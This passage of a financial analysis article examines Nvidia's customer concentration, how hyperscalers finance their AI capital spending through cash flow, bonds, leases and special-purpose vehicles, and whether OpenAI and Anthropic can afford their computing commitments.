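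Payment is generally due shortly after delivery, but Nvidia has given some customers with investment-grade credit ratings between 90 days and a year to pay for large data centers. Those longer terms may help explain why receivables have grown faster than sales, though heavy shipments at the end of a quarter would have the same effect. Receivables equaled about 51 days of the quarter's revenue in January, close to the 53 days in Nvidia's November 2025 memo, and about 60 days by July. That increase is not a sign of trouble, particularly if the customers given more time to pay are the most creditworthy.

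In November 2026 the New York Times reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating Nvidia's accounting, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*. The inquiry is at an early stage, and nobody has established that it concerns receivables.

### The companies that own the chips

Huang's 60% figure for the top five hyperscalers counts end customers. The similar figure of 61% for the October 2025 quarter covers a different group, four direct customers. Nvidia does not name the five hyperscalers in its revenue tables, but Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta are almost certainly among them, and Oracle is a likely fifth.

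When Nvidia introduced the split between Hyperscale and ACIE in May, Gizmodo described it as an attempt to prove to investors that revenue was diversifying. Huang said the business had become so large that dividing it up would help people understand it. Nvidia's first table went back to early 2024. In August, Nvidia revised the whole series after moving one unnamed company from ACIE to Hyperscale.

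The table below uses the revised figures, in billions of dollars. The last column shows the ACIE share Nvidia originally published. The October 2026 figures come from secwatch.observer's summary.

| Quarter to | Hyperscale | ACIE | ACIE share of data center revenue | Share as first published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 10.9 | 11.6 | 52% | 53% |
| July 2024 | 13.4 | 12.9 | 49% | 60% |
| October 2024 | 15.6 | 15.1 | 49% | 56% |
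| January 2025 | 19.9 | 15.6 | 44% | 46% |
| April 2025 | 22.3 | 16.9 | 43% | 55% |
| July 2025 | 24.2 | 16.9 | 41% | 42% |
| October 2025 | 35.1 | 16.1 | 31% | 41% |
| January 2026 | 42.2 | 20.1 | 32% | 46% |
| April 2026 | 43.1 | 32.2 | 43% | 50% |
| July 2026 | 48.7 | 40.3 | 45% | – |
| October 2026 | 60.1 | 47.5 | 44% | – |

The share of data center revenue from outside the hyperscalers was about half in 2024, fell below a third in October 2025, recovered to 45% by July 2026 and then slipped slightly. Hyperscalers accounted for nearly all of the growth in data center revenue over the year to October 2025. Over the following year, ACIE revenue almost tripled and accounted for more than half of the growth.

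After the July quarter, Estrada concluded that Nvidia no longer depended solely on the budgets of four or five large technology companies. Tomasz Tunguz, a venture capitalist, wrote that neoclouds had provided most of the new data center revenue for the first time, and he considered the business healthier and more diversified. But ACIE includes much more than neoclouds, and it had already provided over 90% of the growth in the April quarter. In the October quarter, hyperscalers again provided most of the growth, about 60%.

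Kress's August forecast that ACIE's share would be roughly half is therefore plausible, though the share would have to rise about six percentage points from its October level. That would only return it to its 2024 level. But ACIE customers spent four times as much in the October 2026 quarter as in the spring of 2024, so many of them are new to spending on this scale or have greatly increased their spending.

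### One company that changed category

The two versions of Nvidia's table differ by the purchases of a single company, so subtracting one version from the other shows how much that company bought. It accounted for $18.1 billion of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026, or about 8% of the total. Its purchases of data center products rose from about $0.3 billion in the quarter ending in July 2025 to $4.8 billion in the next quarter and $8.4 billion in the one after that, then fell to $5.2 billion in the quarter ending in April 2026.

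Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management thinks the company is SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket maker, which also owns the AI business formerly known as xAI. Channelchek's *Nvidia's Quiet Growth Engine Is Now Orbiting the Earth* reports his estimate that SpaceX provided about 5% of Nvidia's revenue in the July 2026 quarter, up from about 3% in the April quarter. In an X post quoted by Benzinga, he said the new category made sense because SpaceX would bring eight gigawatts of computing online the next year, which put it alongside Meta and Amazon.

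The unnamed company is plausibly xAI, since its purchases first jumped in the quarter to July 2024, when xAI was building its first large data center in Memphis. But $5.2 billion was more than 6% of Nvidia's revenue in the April quarter, more than double Munster's 3%, so either his estimate was too low or he has the wrong company.

Whoever the buyer is, moving it out of ACIE lowered that category's share of data center revenue in the April quarter from 50% in the first table to 43% in the revised one. If the buyer provided 5% of total revenue in the July quarter, as Munster estimated for SpaceX, putting it back would raise ACIE's share that quarter from 45% to just over half. ACIE is supposed to show how widely demand has spread, so its share should not depend so heavily on one customer.

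The change also makes the July results harder to interpret. S&P Global (2026) found that Hyperscale revenue beat analysts' expectations by 11.7%, while ACIE revenue missed them by 4.1%. The miss may not reflect weaker-than-expected sales to smaller buyers, because analysts had presumably made their forecasts with the company still in ACIE. Moving about $4.8 billion (Munster's estimate) back to ACIE would leave Hyperscale almost exactly in line with expectations and put ACIE about 7% above them.

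Huang's 60% doesn't exactly match either version of the table. In fiscal 2026, the last full fiscal year before he spoke, all hyperscalers made up 55% of data center revenue in the first version and 64% in the revised one. Those amounts were 49% and 57% of Nvidia's total revenue. He may have been rounding, describing expected orders, or counting some of the neocloud capacity that hyperscalers rent.

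### The labs that use the chips

Kress estimates that AI labs will make up about a quarter of Nvidia's business next year, which is the best available measure of how much the company depends on them. If she meant fiscal 2028, that share would be $185 billion of the revenue Nvidia now expects. The estimate can only be approximate because a cloud company can use the same chips for its own products one month and rent them to a lab the next.

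How much the labs add to the concentration depends on where they rent. If hyperscalers owned all the chips behind that one-quarter share, and the rest of the business kept its October proportions, labs would be the users behind almost half of Hyperscale revenue. If ACIE companies owned them all, hyperscalers and labs together would account for about 80% of data center revenue. The actual split is somewhere between these two cases, because labs rent from both groups. OpenAI, for example, has contracts with Microsoft, Oracle and the neocloud CoreWeave. Blackwood (2026) reported in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that all three clouds, along with Google and Nebius, were already running Vera Rubin racks in the October quarter.

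Suppose a lab agrees to rent two gigawatts of new capacity from three suppliers, all of it using Vera Rubin systems. At Kress's figure of $40 billion of Nvidia revenue per gigawatt, that capacity would bring Nvidia $80 billion.

| Owner of the chips | Direct customer | Nvidia's category | Capacity | Nvidia revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hyperscaler | A Taiwanese server maker | Hyperscale | 1 gigawatt | $40 billion |
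| Second hyperscaler | The hyperscaler itself | Hyperscale | 0.5 gigawatts | $20 billion |
| Neocloud | An American server maker | ACIE | 0.5 gigawatts | $20 billion |

Nvidia would record sales to three direct customers, and three end customers would own the chips. The lab would not appear anywhere, although its plans accounted for all $80 billion, or about 11% of the revenue Nvidia expects in fiscal 2028. Nvidia would have to disclose a share that large if the lab bought the chips itself. If the lab halved its plans before the suppliers had ordered anything, Nvidia would lose $40 billion of expected sales across both categories, and the cuts could look like separate decisions by three companies.

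SpaceX agreed to rent its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia processors, to Anthropic, according to AllMind AI's *SpaceX to rent Memphis data center to Anthropic in big AI tie-up*. If Munster is right about the reclassification, Nvidia's sales of those processors moved from ACIE to Hyperscale in the revised table, although Anthropic was the user either way. SpaceX has also signed a hosting agreement with Google, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Wins Exclusive SpaceX Pact For Space-Based AI Servers*, so even two companies classed as hyperscalers may not be independent sources of demand.

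The same deal supports Kress's claim that other customers can take over unwanted chips. SpaceX's AI business had built Colossus 1 for its own models. When the company chose to rent it out, a rival lab that needed more computing power took it.

Counting users instead of buyers can also make Nvidia's sales look less concentrated. A hyperscaler rents some chips to thousands of companies and uses others for its own search, advertising and software, so its purchases depend on many sources of demand even though one management team approves them. The labs' one-quarter share is more concentrated because each lab signs for very large amounts of capacity at a time.

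A lab that rents from several suppliers can also inflate the customer forecasts behind the $1 trillion. Suppose the lab in the example wants another gigawatt and invites all three suppliers to bid. If each expects to win and tells Nvidia so, their forecasts will include three gigawatts, or $120 billion of Rubin systems, for a lab that needs $40 billion. Nvidia talks to the labs directly and can probably remove much of this double counting. Purchase orders are less likely to be double-counted, since a supplier has good reason to wait until it has won the contract before ordering the chips.

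## How the largest cloud companies pay for their chips

Hyperscalers bought more than half of what Nvidia sold to data centers in the October 2026 quarter. They used to pay for such purchases out of profits from advertising, software and cloud services, with plenty left over. By the third quarter of 2026, most of them no longer could. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that four of the five biggest spenders, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, had negative free cash flow, while Microsoft did not. Free cash flow is the cash left from a company's operations after capital spending, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips.

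Together the five companies plan up to $828 billion of capital spending in 2026. The table leaves out SpaceX, which accounts for up to $88 billion of that, and adds Oracle. Oracle's figure is its December 2025 plan for the fiscal year ending in May 2026.

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Free cash flow, latest quarter | Guidance on later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | Negative | – |
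| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | –$9.1 billion | "Significantly" higher spending in 2027 |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | $18.6 billion | $175 billion in the fiscal year to June 2027 |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion | Negative | Continued heavy investment |
| Oracle | About $50 billion | Negative | Positive free cash flow in 2028 |

### Cash from the business

Microsoft still covers its capital spending with cash from its operations. Those operations brought in $58 billion in the quarter to September, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, which implies that the company paid about $39 billion in cash for property and equipment. That left enough to cover the $10.2 billion it returned to shareholders in dividends and buybacks, as reported in its *FY27 Q1* earnings release. Microsoft's headline figure for capital spending is higher, at $45.2 billion, mainly because it includes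 finance leases, long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases.

Alphabet, Google's parent, generated $42.3 billion from its operations and spent $51.4 billion, more than double what it spent a year before, according to Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026). Its free cash flow had already turned negative in the previous quarter, for the first time in its 22 years as a public company, according to Semafor's *Alphabet's free cash flow turns negative* (2026).

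The October figures make Alphabet look weaker than it is. Operating profit rose by 30%, but taxes, unpaid customer bills, inventory and similar items reduced cash by $17.4 billion, after adding almost $4 billion a year earlier. Without that reduction, operations would have brought in nearly $60 billion, enough to cover the quarter's capital spending. That would not cover the next quarter, because Alphabet has to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion by the end of December to meet its plan for the year.

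Little of this strain shows up in profits. Accounting rules spread the cost of chips and buildings over the years of their use, so Alphabet's depreciation charge for the quarter was $8.4 billion, about a sixth of what it spent. The rest will reduce profits later, and the timing depends on how long the chips keep their value.

### Bonds and new shares

Alphabet raised far more outside money than it needed to close the gap. In the third quarter it sold $28.7 billion of notes, a form of bond, and $12.4 billion of new shares. In June it had announced raising $84.8 billion from shareholders, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway (Gerut, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, 2026). Alphabet has also stopped buying back its stock. Its long-term debt grew almost sixfold in a year (凤凰网, *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧*, 2026).

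The independent analyst Luke Lango told clients that Alphabet was now building with shareholders' money instead of its own cash. He called this "a 'how do we pay for it' problem" and did not doubt demand. Google Cloud's results support his view of demand, since its revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion and its profit margin widened.

Outside funding can shrink faster than advertising revenue, however. Worldwide borrowing for AI fell from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026). One data center executive told the Financial Times, "It's much harder today to finance a data centre." Parekh named neoclouds, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank as the borrowers facing tighter terms. Alphabet sold its notes in the same three months that borrowing fell, so lenders still seem to distinguish sharply between strong and weak companies.

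### Leases

A hyperscaler can also rent a data center that someone else has borrowed money to build. A lease becomes a liability on the tenant's balance sheet only when it begins, so a company can commit to decades of rent on unfinished buildings without reporting more debt. Morgan Stanley's estimate of such off-balance-sheet commitments at seven large technology companies is close to the Fed's $3 trillion. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reports that the debt and leases on the companies' balance sheets total only about $770 billion.

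Bloomberg made a similar count in late October for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese summary, reports that the five had $1.3 trillion of future lease payments and $1.9 trillion of other purchase commitments. Meta's commitments came to more than $800 billion, nearly half of it for leases that had not yet begun. Some of these leases run for 30 years. If Meta paid $400 billion of rent evenly over 20 years, it would pay $20 billion a year, about a seventh of its capital spending in 2026. Meta can pay this large amount from its present business.

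Alphabet relies more on purchase contracts than on leases. Its quarterly filing listed $924.4 billion of purchase contracts and $130.5 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). The contracts cover chips, servers, electricity and video rights.

The same filing lists $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees, under which Alphabet would pay for other companies' data centers and power equipment if the tenants or buyers failed to. The figure was $5.7 billion at the end of 2025, according to edgar.tools' *Commitments and Contingencies*, although it may have covered fewer kinds of support. Nvidia, which counts Alphabet among its largest customers, has guarantees of a similar size, up to $108.5 billion. Together, the two companies' guarantees total as much as $207 billion. That is well above the roughly $120 billion that Cape Fear Advisors'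 reading of the Fed's report suggested for all seven companies, presumably because the Fed used earlier filings.

### How Meta financed Hyperion

Some companies go further and finance a data center through a special-purpose vehicle. Meta did this in October 2025 with Hyperion, a very large campus it is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana. The deal worked as follows:

1. Meta and funds run by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, formed a joint venture to own the campus. Blue Owl's funds took 80% and Meta kept 20%.
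2. A special-purpose vehicle on Blue Owl's side sold about $27 billion of bonds. The fund manager Pimco was the largest buyer. The money pays for the buildings and for long-lived power, cooling and network equipment.
3. Meta agreed to rent the campus from the joint venture. The leases run for four years at first, and Meta can extend them. Its rent will repay the bondholders.
4. Meta also guaranteed part of the campus's value for the first 16 years of operation. If it leaves during that time and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta has to pay compensation up to a cap.

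Meta does not control the joint venture and did not issue the bonds, so the $27 billion does not count as Meta's debt. The short leases also reduce the liability Meta reports, because it has to include only the rent it has firmly agreed to pay. The bondholders still rely on Meta's guarantee, because without it they would be lending for more than 20 years against a four-year lease.

This arrangement costs Meta more than borrowing directly. The bonds carry interest of about 6.6%, roughly one percentage point more than Meta paid on its own long-term bonds that fall, a difference of about $270 million a year on $27 billion. In return, Meta reports less debt and can leave the campus at a limited cost if it turns out not to need it.

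None of the $27 billion pays for Nvidia's chips. Meta has to buy the computers itself, and they could easily cost more than the campus, since Vera Rubin systems cost about $40 billion per gigawatt. Deals like Hyperion help Nvidia because the cash Meta doesn't spend on buildings and cooling is available for servers. But construction will continue for several years, so many of Hyperion's chips will probably arrive too late to count toward Huang's forecast.

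### Oracle's reliance on borrowing

Oracle was the first large technology company whose AI data centers pushed its free cash flow below zero, according to IT之家's summary. Its database and business software sales are profitable but much smaller than Google's advertising business or Microsoft's software business. In February 2026 Oracle said it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year, roughly as much as its planned capital spending for the fiscal year then under way. About half would come from borrowing and the rest from selling shares and similar securities.

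In late October Oracle told investors that it expected positive free cash flow by 2028. If Oracle is right, it will depend on outside money through 2027, the last year of Huang's forecast. If companies could no longer sell bonds, Microsoft could manage by ending its buybacks, and Alphabet could cut its spending to what its own cash flow covers. Oracle would have to stop some projects or find someone else to pay for them.

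Oracle is already looking for ways to reduce its own initial outlay, and plans to use vendor financing and prepayments from customers. Prepayments shift the burden to the companies renting the capacity, including AI labs that have to raise the money themselves, while vendor financing shifts it to Oracle's suppliers, of which Nvidia is presumably one of the largest.

Oracle's budget is small enough that even a severe cut would cost Nvidia much less than a modest cut at Amazon or Alphabet. Oracle's difficulties matter more as a warning about how lenders treat a company with large contracts but little spare cash.

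### How much of the spending reaches Nvidia

Much capital spending goes to things other than Nvidia's chips, although it is often treated as a measure of demand for them. Alphabet planned to put about 60% of its 2026 budget into servers and the rest into data centers and networking equipment, according to S&P Global (2026). A Brookings Institution study found that computing equipment makes up two-thirds of a data center's cost, as Slashdot's *Just How Big is the AI Buildout* (2026) reported. If the same proportions held across the $828 billion, $500 billion to $550 billion would go to equipment. Nvidia would share that money with the makers of memory, storage, other processors and servers.

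Nvidia's accounts give a better idea of its share of this spending. Its Hyperscale revenue was $151.9 billion in the first three quarters of fiscal 2027. If hyperscalers make up the same share of sales in the January quarter as in the October quarter, Nvidia's guidance implies about $67 billion more, bringing the year's total to roughly $220 billion. That is a little over a quarter of the five companies' planned capital spending and about two-fifths of what they probably spend on equipment.

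The two sets of figures are not fully comparable. Nvidia's category includes Oracle and other companies outside the five, which makes the share look too high. But hyperscalers also rent Nvidia chips. Alphabet warned in July that its profit margins would suffer because it was using expensive capacity from other clouds to make up for shortages, and any Nvidia chips in those clouds would be counted in another company's capital spending.

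Even a rough estimate of Nvidia's share of hyperscalers' capital spending helps test the forecast. Several banks, including Evercore and Bank of America, have forecast $1 trillion of AI capital spending in 2027. If Nvidia again received a little over a quarter of it, its revenue from hyperscalers would be about $265 billion that year.

To reach Huang's $1 trillion, Nvidia has to sell about $450 billion of Blackwell and Rubin products from February through December 2027. Hyperscalers would have to buy about $250 billion of that if the mix of customers stayed as it was in October. If their budgets grew by about a fifth and Nvidia's share stayed the same, they would spend about $265 billion a year with Nvidia, or about $243 billion over those eleven months. That is nearly the amount required, so the forecast could come true without faster growth in their budgets.

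To meet Nvidia's guidance of 75% growth in fiscal 2028 with the same mix of customers, hyperscalers would have to spend much more with Nvidia, about $385 billion, or nearly 40% of the $1 trillion the banks forecast. Either Nvidia expects a much larger share of their budgets, or its customers have told it about bigger budgets than the banks forecast. The second explanation seems more likely, because the banks' forecasts date from April and Alphabet has since raised its plan for 2026. Gerut reports that Alphabet's spending is expected to rise from $200 billion in 2026 to $300 billion in 2027, although the company said in July only that the increase would be significant.

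### Google's and Amazon's own chips

Nvidia's share of these budgets could also fall because its largest customers design their own chips. Google has made its tensor processing units (TPUs) for about a decade and trains its Gemini models on them. Amazon's equivalent is Trainium. Microsoft and Meta also have their own chips but use them less.

Google and Amazon now supply their own chips in large volumes. Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to use up to one million of Google's TPUs. That month, Amazon opened Project Rainier, a group of data centers with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic's use, and said Anthropic would be using more than a million by the end of the year. A Trainium2 does much less work than a Blackwell GPU, so the numbers are not directly comparable with Nvidia's. Running large models on these chips reduces Anthropic's need for Nvidia's.

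Until 2026, customers could use TPUs only by renting them from Google's cloud. Google then began selling complete TPU systems and recorded its first revenue from them in the quarter to June, according to Fierce Network's *Google Cloud surges, but Alphabet's AI capex problem grows*. Most of the revenue from the deals signed by then will arrive in 2027. In the September quarter, Google called TPU sales "a meaningful contributor" to its cloud growth, and Alphabet's inventory reached $13.3 billion, up from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025. Alphabet has not explained the increase, but the most likely reason is TPU systems waiting for delivery.

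One $16.8 billion contract is with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google holds a minority stake. Google is thus selling to a company it partly owns, much as Nvidia does. The contract forms part of Google Cloud's backlog, revenue under contract that it has not yet delivered, which stood at $567.7 billion. (OpenAI and Anthropic account for about half of the backlog at the largest cloud companies, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*.)

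When Google sells TPU systems to other companies, it can compete for any of Nvidia's customers, rather than only replacing chips it might have bought from Nvidia for its own data centers. This competition has not visibly hurt Nvidia so far. Its Hyperscale revenue rose by 71% in the year to October 2026, and it says it could have sold more chips than it could make. As long as demand exceeds Nvidia's supply, TPUs and Trainium mostly serve demand that Nvidia could not have met.

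The danger for Nvidia in 2027 is that much of the growth in spending may come from Alphabet, which uses its own chips, called TPUs. Alphabet's capital spending rose by 114% in the year to the September quarter, compared with 30% at Microsoft. If Alphabet adds $100 billion in 2027 and puts 60% of it into servers, TPUs could take a large part of that $60 billion. Nvidia would then get less than a quarter of the growth in hyperscalers' budgets, even if it kept all its existing business.

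### What the companies could cut

These companies have more room to cut back than their $3.2 trillion of leases and purchase contracts suggests, because much of that money is unrelated to chips for 2027. The total includes electricity, buildings and programming rights, and some of the payments are decades away. Alphabet alone accounts for almost half of the purchase contracts. Its total had passed $800 billion by July, according to Fortune (2026), and was more than $100 billion higher three months later.

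Chip purchases are one of the easier expenses for cloud companies to postpone. In July 2026, when an analyst asked about the risk of building too much, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said most of the spending went on short-lived equipment such as CPUs and GPUs, so Microsoft could adjust its pace if demand slowed, according to Statementdog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language summary of the call. That flexibility should reassure Microsoft's shareholders more than Nvidia's. A company that has signed a 15-year lease has to keep paying rent even if demand slows, but it can wait a few months before ordering more racks.

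Microsoft has since shifted even more of its budget to chips. Cailian Press (2026) reported that short-lived equipment made up about 75% of Microsoft's capital spending in the September quarter, up from 50% a year earlier. Total capital spending grew by 30%, so spending on such equipment nearly doubled, from about $17 billion to $34 billion. Microsoft can't repeat that shift, because only a quarter of its capital spending now goes to anything else. It plans to spend $175 billion in the fiscal year, which leaves about $43 billion for each of the next three quarters, slightly less than it spent in the September quarter. Unless Microsoft raises the plan, its chip purchases will level off in the first half of 2027.

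Investors have started to reward restraint in capital spending. Microsoft's capital spending was more than $5 billion below analysts' expectations, and its shares rose over 2% in late trading on 28 October. Alphabet reported the same evening and its shares fell more than 11%, although disappointing growth in search advertising was part of the reason. Two days later the Nasdaq lost 2.9%, partly because of worries about AI spending and a weak forecast from Intel.

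Executives did not cut spending in response. Alphabet kept its plan for 2026, and Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, said the company expected to keep investing heavily. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had already compared current spending to the early years of Amazon's cloud business, when the company invested for years before demand caught up, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*. Alphabet had faced a similar reaction in July, when its shares fell by 7% after it raised its budget for the third time that year, and it spent over $6 billion more in the following quarter.

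Nvidia's guidance is further evidence that orders held up. The company raised its growth forecast more than two weeks after the October sell-off and has since repeated it. Kress would have had little reason to do either if a large customer had begun to withdraw. But most hyperscalers have yet to set firm budgets for 2027. Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, has promised more detail with the company's fourth-quarter results in early 2027, when about eleven months of Huang's forecast period will remain.

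## Whether AI labs can pay for the computing they have ordered

Much of what the cloud companies are building for 2027 is for OpenAI and Anthropic. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $1.57 trillion of signed contracts for AI computing. OpenAI's contracts come to $730 billion and Anthropic's to $672 billion, together about 89% of the total. Microsoft is third at $71 billion. These are face values and include the upper limits of some flexible contracts, but the two labs' commitments are more than ten times what they together earn in a year.

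Most of the money the labs owe for computing falls due after Huang's forecast ends, so Nvidia's sales in 2027 depend more on whether computing suppliers and their lenders trust the labs enough to keep buying and financing chips for them.

### How OpenAI's contract with Oracle becomes an Nvidia sale

In July 2025 OpenAI and Oracle announced plans for 4.5 gigawatts of data centers in the United States for OpenAI's Stargate building program. That September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI would pay Oracle about $300 billion over roughly five years, starting in 2027. Oracle had just told investors that its backlog of contracted revenue had risen from $138 billion to $455 billion in one quarter. OpenAI's contract probably explains most of the increase. By September 2026 the backlog had reached $664 billion (Moadel, 2026, *Oracle Surges 7% as AI Cloud Backlog Hits $664B*).

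A cloud company collects no cash from its backlog until it delivers, so Oracle had to raise money to build before OpenAI owed it rent. It completed this fundraising with a $20 billion sale of debt and shares in November 2026. On 20 November, Oracle said it now had all the funding it needed for the OpenAI contract (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). The funding includes vendor financing from suppliers that Oracle did not name. Oracle also said that any media reports to the contrary would be wrong, but did not specify which ones.

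Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trained its Astra-6 model, is nearly complete. At the next campus, a site of about one gigawatt in Shackelford, Texas, Oracle expected to hand over Vera Rubin racks within weeks. Nvidia is usually paid for such racks soon after it ships them, while OpenAI spreads its payments for using them over several years.

Oracle would have to pay Nvidia well before OpenAI's rent covered the expense. If OpenAI pays $300 billion evenly over five years for 4.5 gigawatts, Oracle receives about $13 billion a year per gigawatt. At $40 billion of Vera Rubin systems per gigawatt, Oracle would need three years of rent to recover what it paid Nvidia, before counting buildings, power or interest. The systems for a single gigawatt would also cost nearly as much as the $50 billion in total spending Oracle planned for its last fiscal year.

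The size of OpenAI's contract seems unchanged since 2025, as AIStockWire still lists it at about $300 billion. But by March 2026 OpenAI was moving away from building its own data centers and toward renting from Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon, according to *The day tech stood still to watch the Jensen Huang show* (Oreskovic, 2026). Renting reduces OpenAI's upfront spending and leaves more of the borrowing to its suppliers.

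If OpenAI could not pay its rent in 2029, Nvidia would not have to refund the money for racks it delivered in 2026. But a lender deciding in 2027 whether to finance another campus has to consider the labs' ability to pay in 2029, so doubts about those later payments can reduce Nvidia's sales well before a lab misses one.

### Half of the cloud backlog comes from two labs

OpenAI and Anthropic account for about half of the largest cloud companies' combined backlog of roughly $2 trillion. The contracts on AIStockWire's list make up about $800 billion of that half. Oracle has $300 billion, all from OpenAI, Microsoft has $250 billion from OpenAI under an October 2025 agreement, and Amazon has $248 billion from both labs. Most of the remaining $200 billion is probably Anthropic's business with Google.

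On these figures, OpenAI accounts for about 45% of Oracle's backlog, and Anthropic might account for around a third of Google Cloud's. Google could survive the loss of such a customer far more easily than Oracle could, because it has advertising profits.

Customers usually pay little of a backlog in advance. At the end of September 2026, they had prepaid about $10 billion of CoreWeave's $132.5 billion backlog (Sean, 2026, *Revenue Backlog vs RPO*). The labs will have to earn or raise most of the rest, and their own customers have committed to very little future spending. Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted future revenue in June (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Four-fifths of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses paying for what they used, and many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with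 little or no notice.

Investors already treat the suppliers' prospects as dependent on the labs. On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion, compared with a figure of about $70 billion that had been circulating. During trading that day, CoreWeave's shares fell 8%, Oracle's 6% and Nvidia's 3%, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The circulating figure was higher because investors had adjusted OpenAI's revenue to make it comparable with Anthropic's, which includes sales made through cloud partners. OpenAI excludes those sales from its own figure, so the gap did not mean that it had lost business.

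### What the labs earn, lose and owe

OpenAI and Anthropic both grew by almost half in the third quarter of 2026, but only Anthropic came close to covering its costs.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth from the previous quarter | Nearly 50% | 47% |
| Annualized revenue | About $50 billion (late November) | About $68 billion (four times the quarter) |
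| Operating result | Not published | –$0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | –$10.9 billion | +$2.5 billion |
| Large share sales in 2026 | $122 billion (March) | $65 billion (May), $81.3 billion (November) |
| Computing commitments | $730 billion of known contracts | $895 billion, including some other infrastructure |

The adjusted results exclude employees' pay in shares, which came to another $2.6 billion at OpenAI, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI's adjusted loss was $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the previous quarter. Operating losses are not the same as cash spent, but OpenAI clearly can't pay for its present computing out of revenue, let alone the computing it has ordered.

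In February 2026, OpenAI gave investors a target of about $600 billion for computing by 2030. A July presentation put spending on computing and infrastructure at $856 billion for 2026 to 2030 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*), although this figure may cover more than the first. OpenAI expected its revenue to rise from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, and expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it took in over the five years. That projected shortfall had fallen from about $305 billion in May, even as planned spending rose, because partners are financing much of the construction.

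Anthropic's figures are firmer because it had to publish them before its initial public offering (IPO). Nearly all of its $23.3 billion net loss for the quarter was an accounting charge, recorded because a rise in the company's value made notes convertible into its shares more expensive to settle. The small operating loss came mainly from computing bought at short notice (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*) and from $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations.

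The $895 billion is spread over almost twenty years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) gives the schedule:

| When due | Amount |
|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | About $378 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $448 billion |

Anthropic expects to pay a further $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements that set no fixed amount. Much of the total will not go to Nvidia, since Anthropic also runs its models on Google's and Amazon's chips. Like Nvidia, the chip designer Broadcom is helping the labs buy computing. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) reports that one company that buys Google chips and leases them to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, most of it guaranteed by Broadcom. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026)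 reports that Broadcom could also provide up to $42 billion of financing for the data centers that Anthropic plans to control itself.

### How fast revenue would have to grow

A lab does not need new capital if its revenue covers its computing payments and its other costs. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion, spent $5.6 billion on computing, and had an adjusted operating margin of 19%. Its other costs, excluding pay in shares, were therefore about a third of revenue. If that proportion holds, Anthropic can spend two-thirds of its revenue on computing, and it needs about $105 billion of revenue to cover the $69.8 billion in computing payments due in the year to September 2027.

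OpenAI has not published a schedule of payments. The estimate below assumes that its $856 billion of spending rises at the same steady rate as its planned revenue, about 77% a year, which puts $72 billion of that spending in 2027. It also assumes that OpenAI has the same proportion of other costs as Anthropic. This assumption is generous to OpenAI, whose total costs in the September quarter were about twice its revenue.

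| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | October 2026 to September 2027 | Calendar 2027 |
| Computing payments | $69.8 billion | About $72 billion |
| Revenue needed | About $105 billion | About $107 billion |
| Quarterly revenue at the start | $17.0 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Growth needed each quarter | 18% | 33% |

Growth of 18% a quarter would nearly double Anthropic's revenue in a year, but it is well below the 47% the company has just achieved. After that, growth of less than 20% a year would cover the fixed payments due by the end of 2030, which average $116 billion a year. If all the payments without a fixed amount also came due by then, the average would be about $166 billion a year, and Anthropic would need annual revenue of roughly $250 billion to cover it.

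OpenAI's revenue would need to grow by a third every quarter throughout 2027. It grew faster than that in the September quarter, but annualized revenue was roughly the same in late November as two months earlier. OpenAI itself doesn't plan to cover all its spending from revenue. To close the projected $278 billion shortfall through sales alone, with costs as planned, it would have to increase revenue by about 95% a year instead of 77%, reaching about $525 billion in 2030. It would also have to serve the additional customers without buying more computing.

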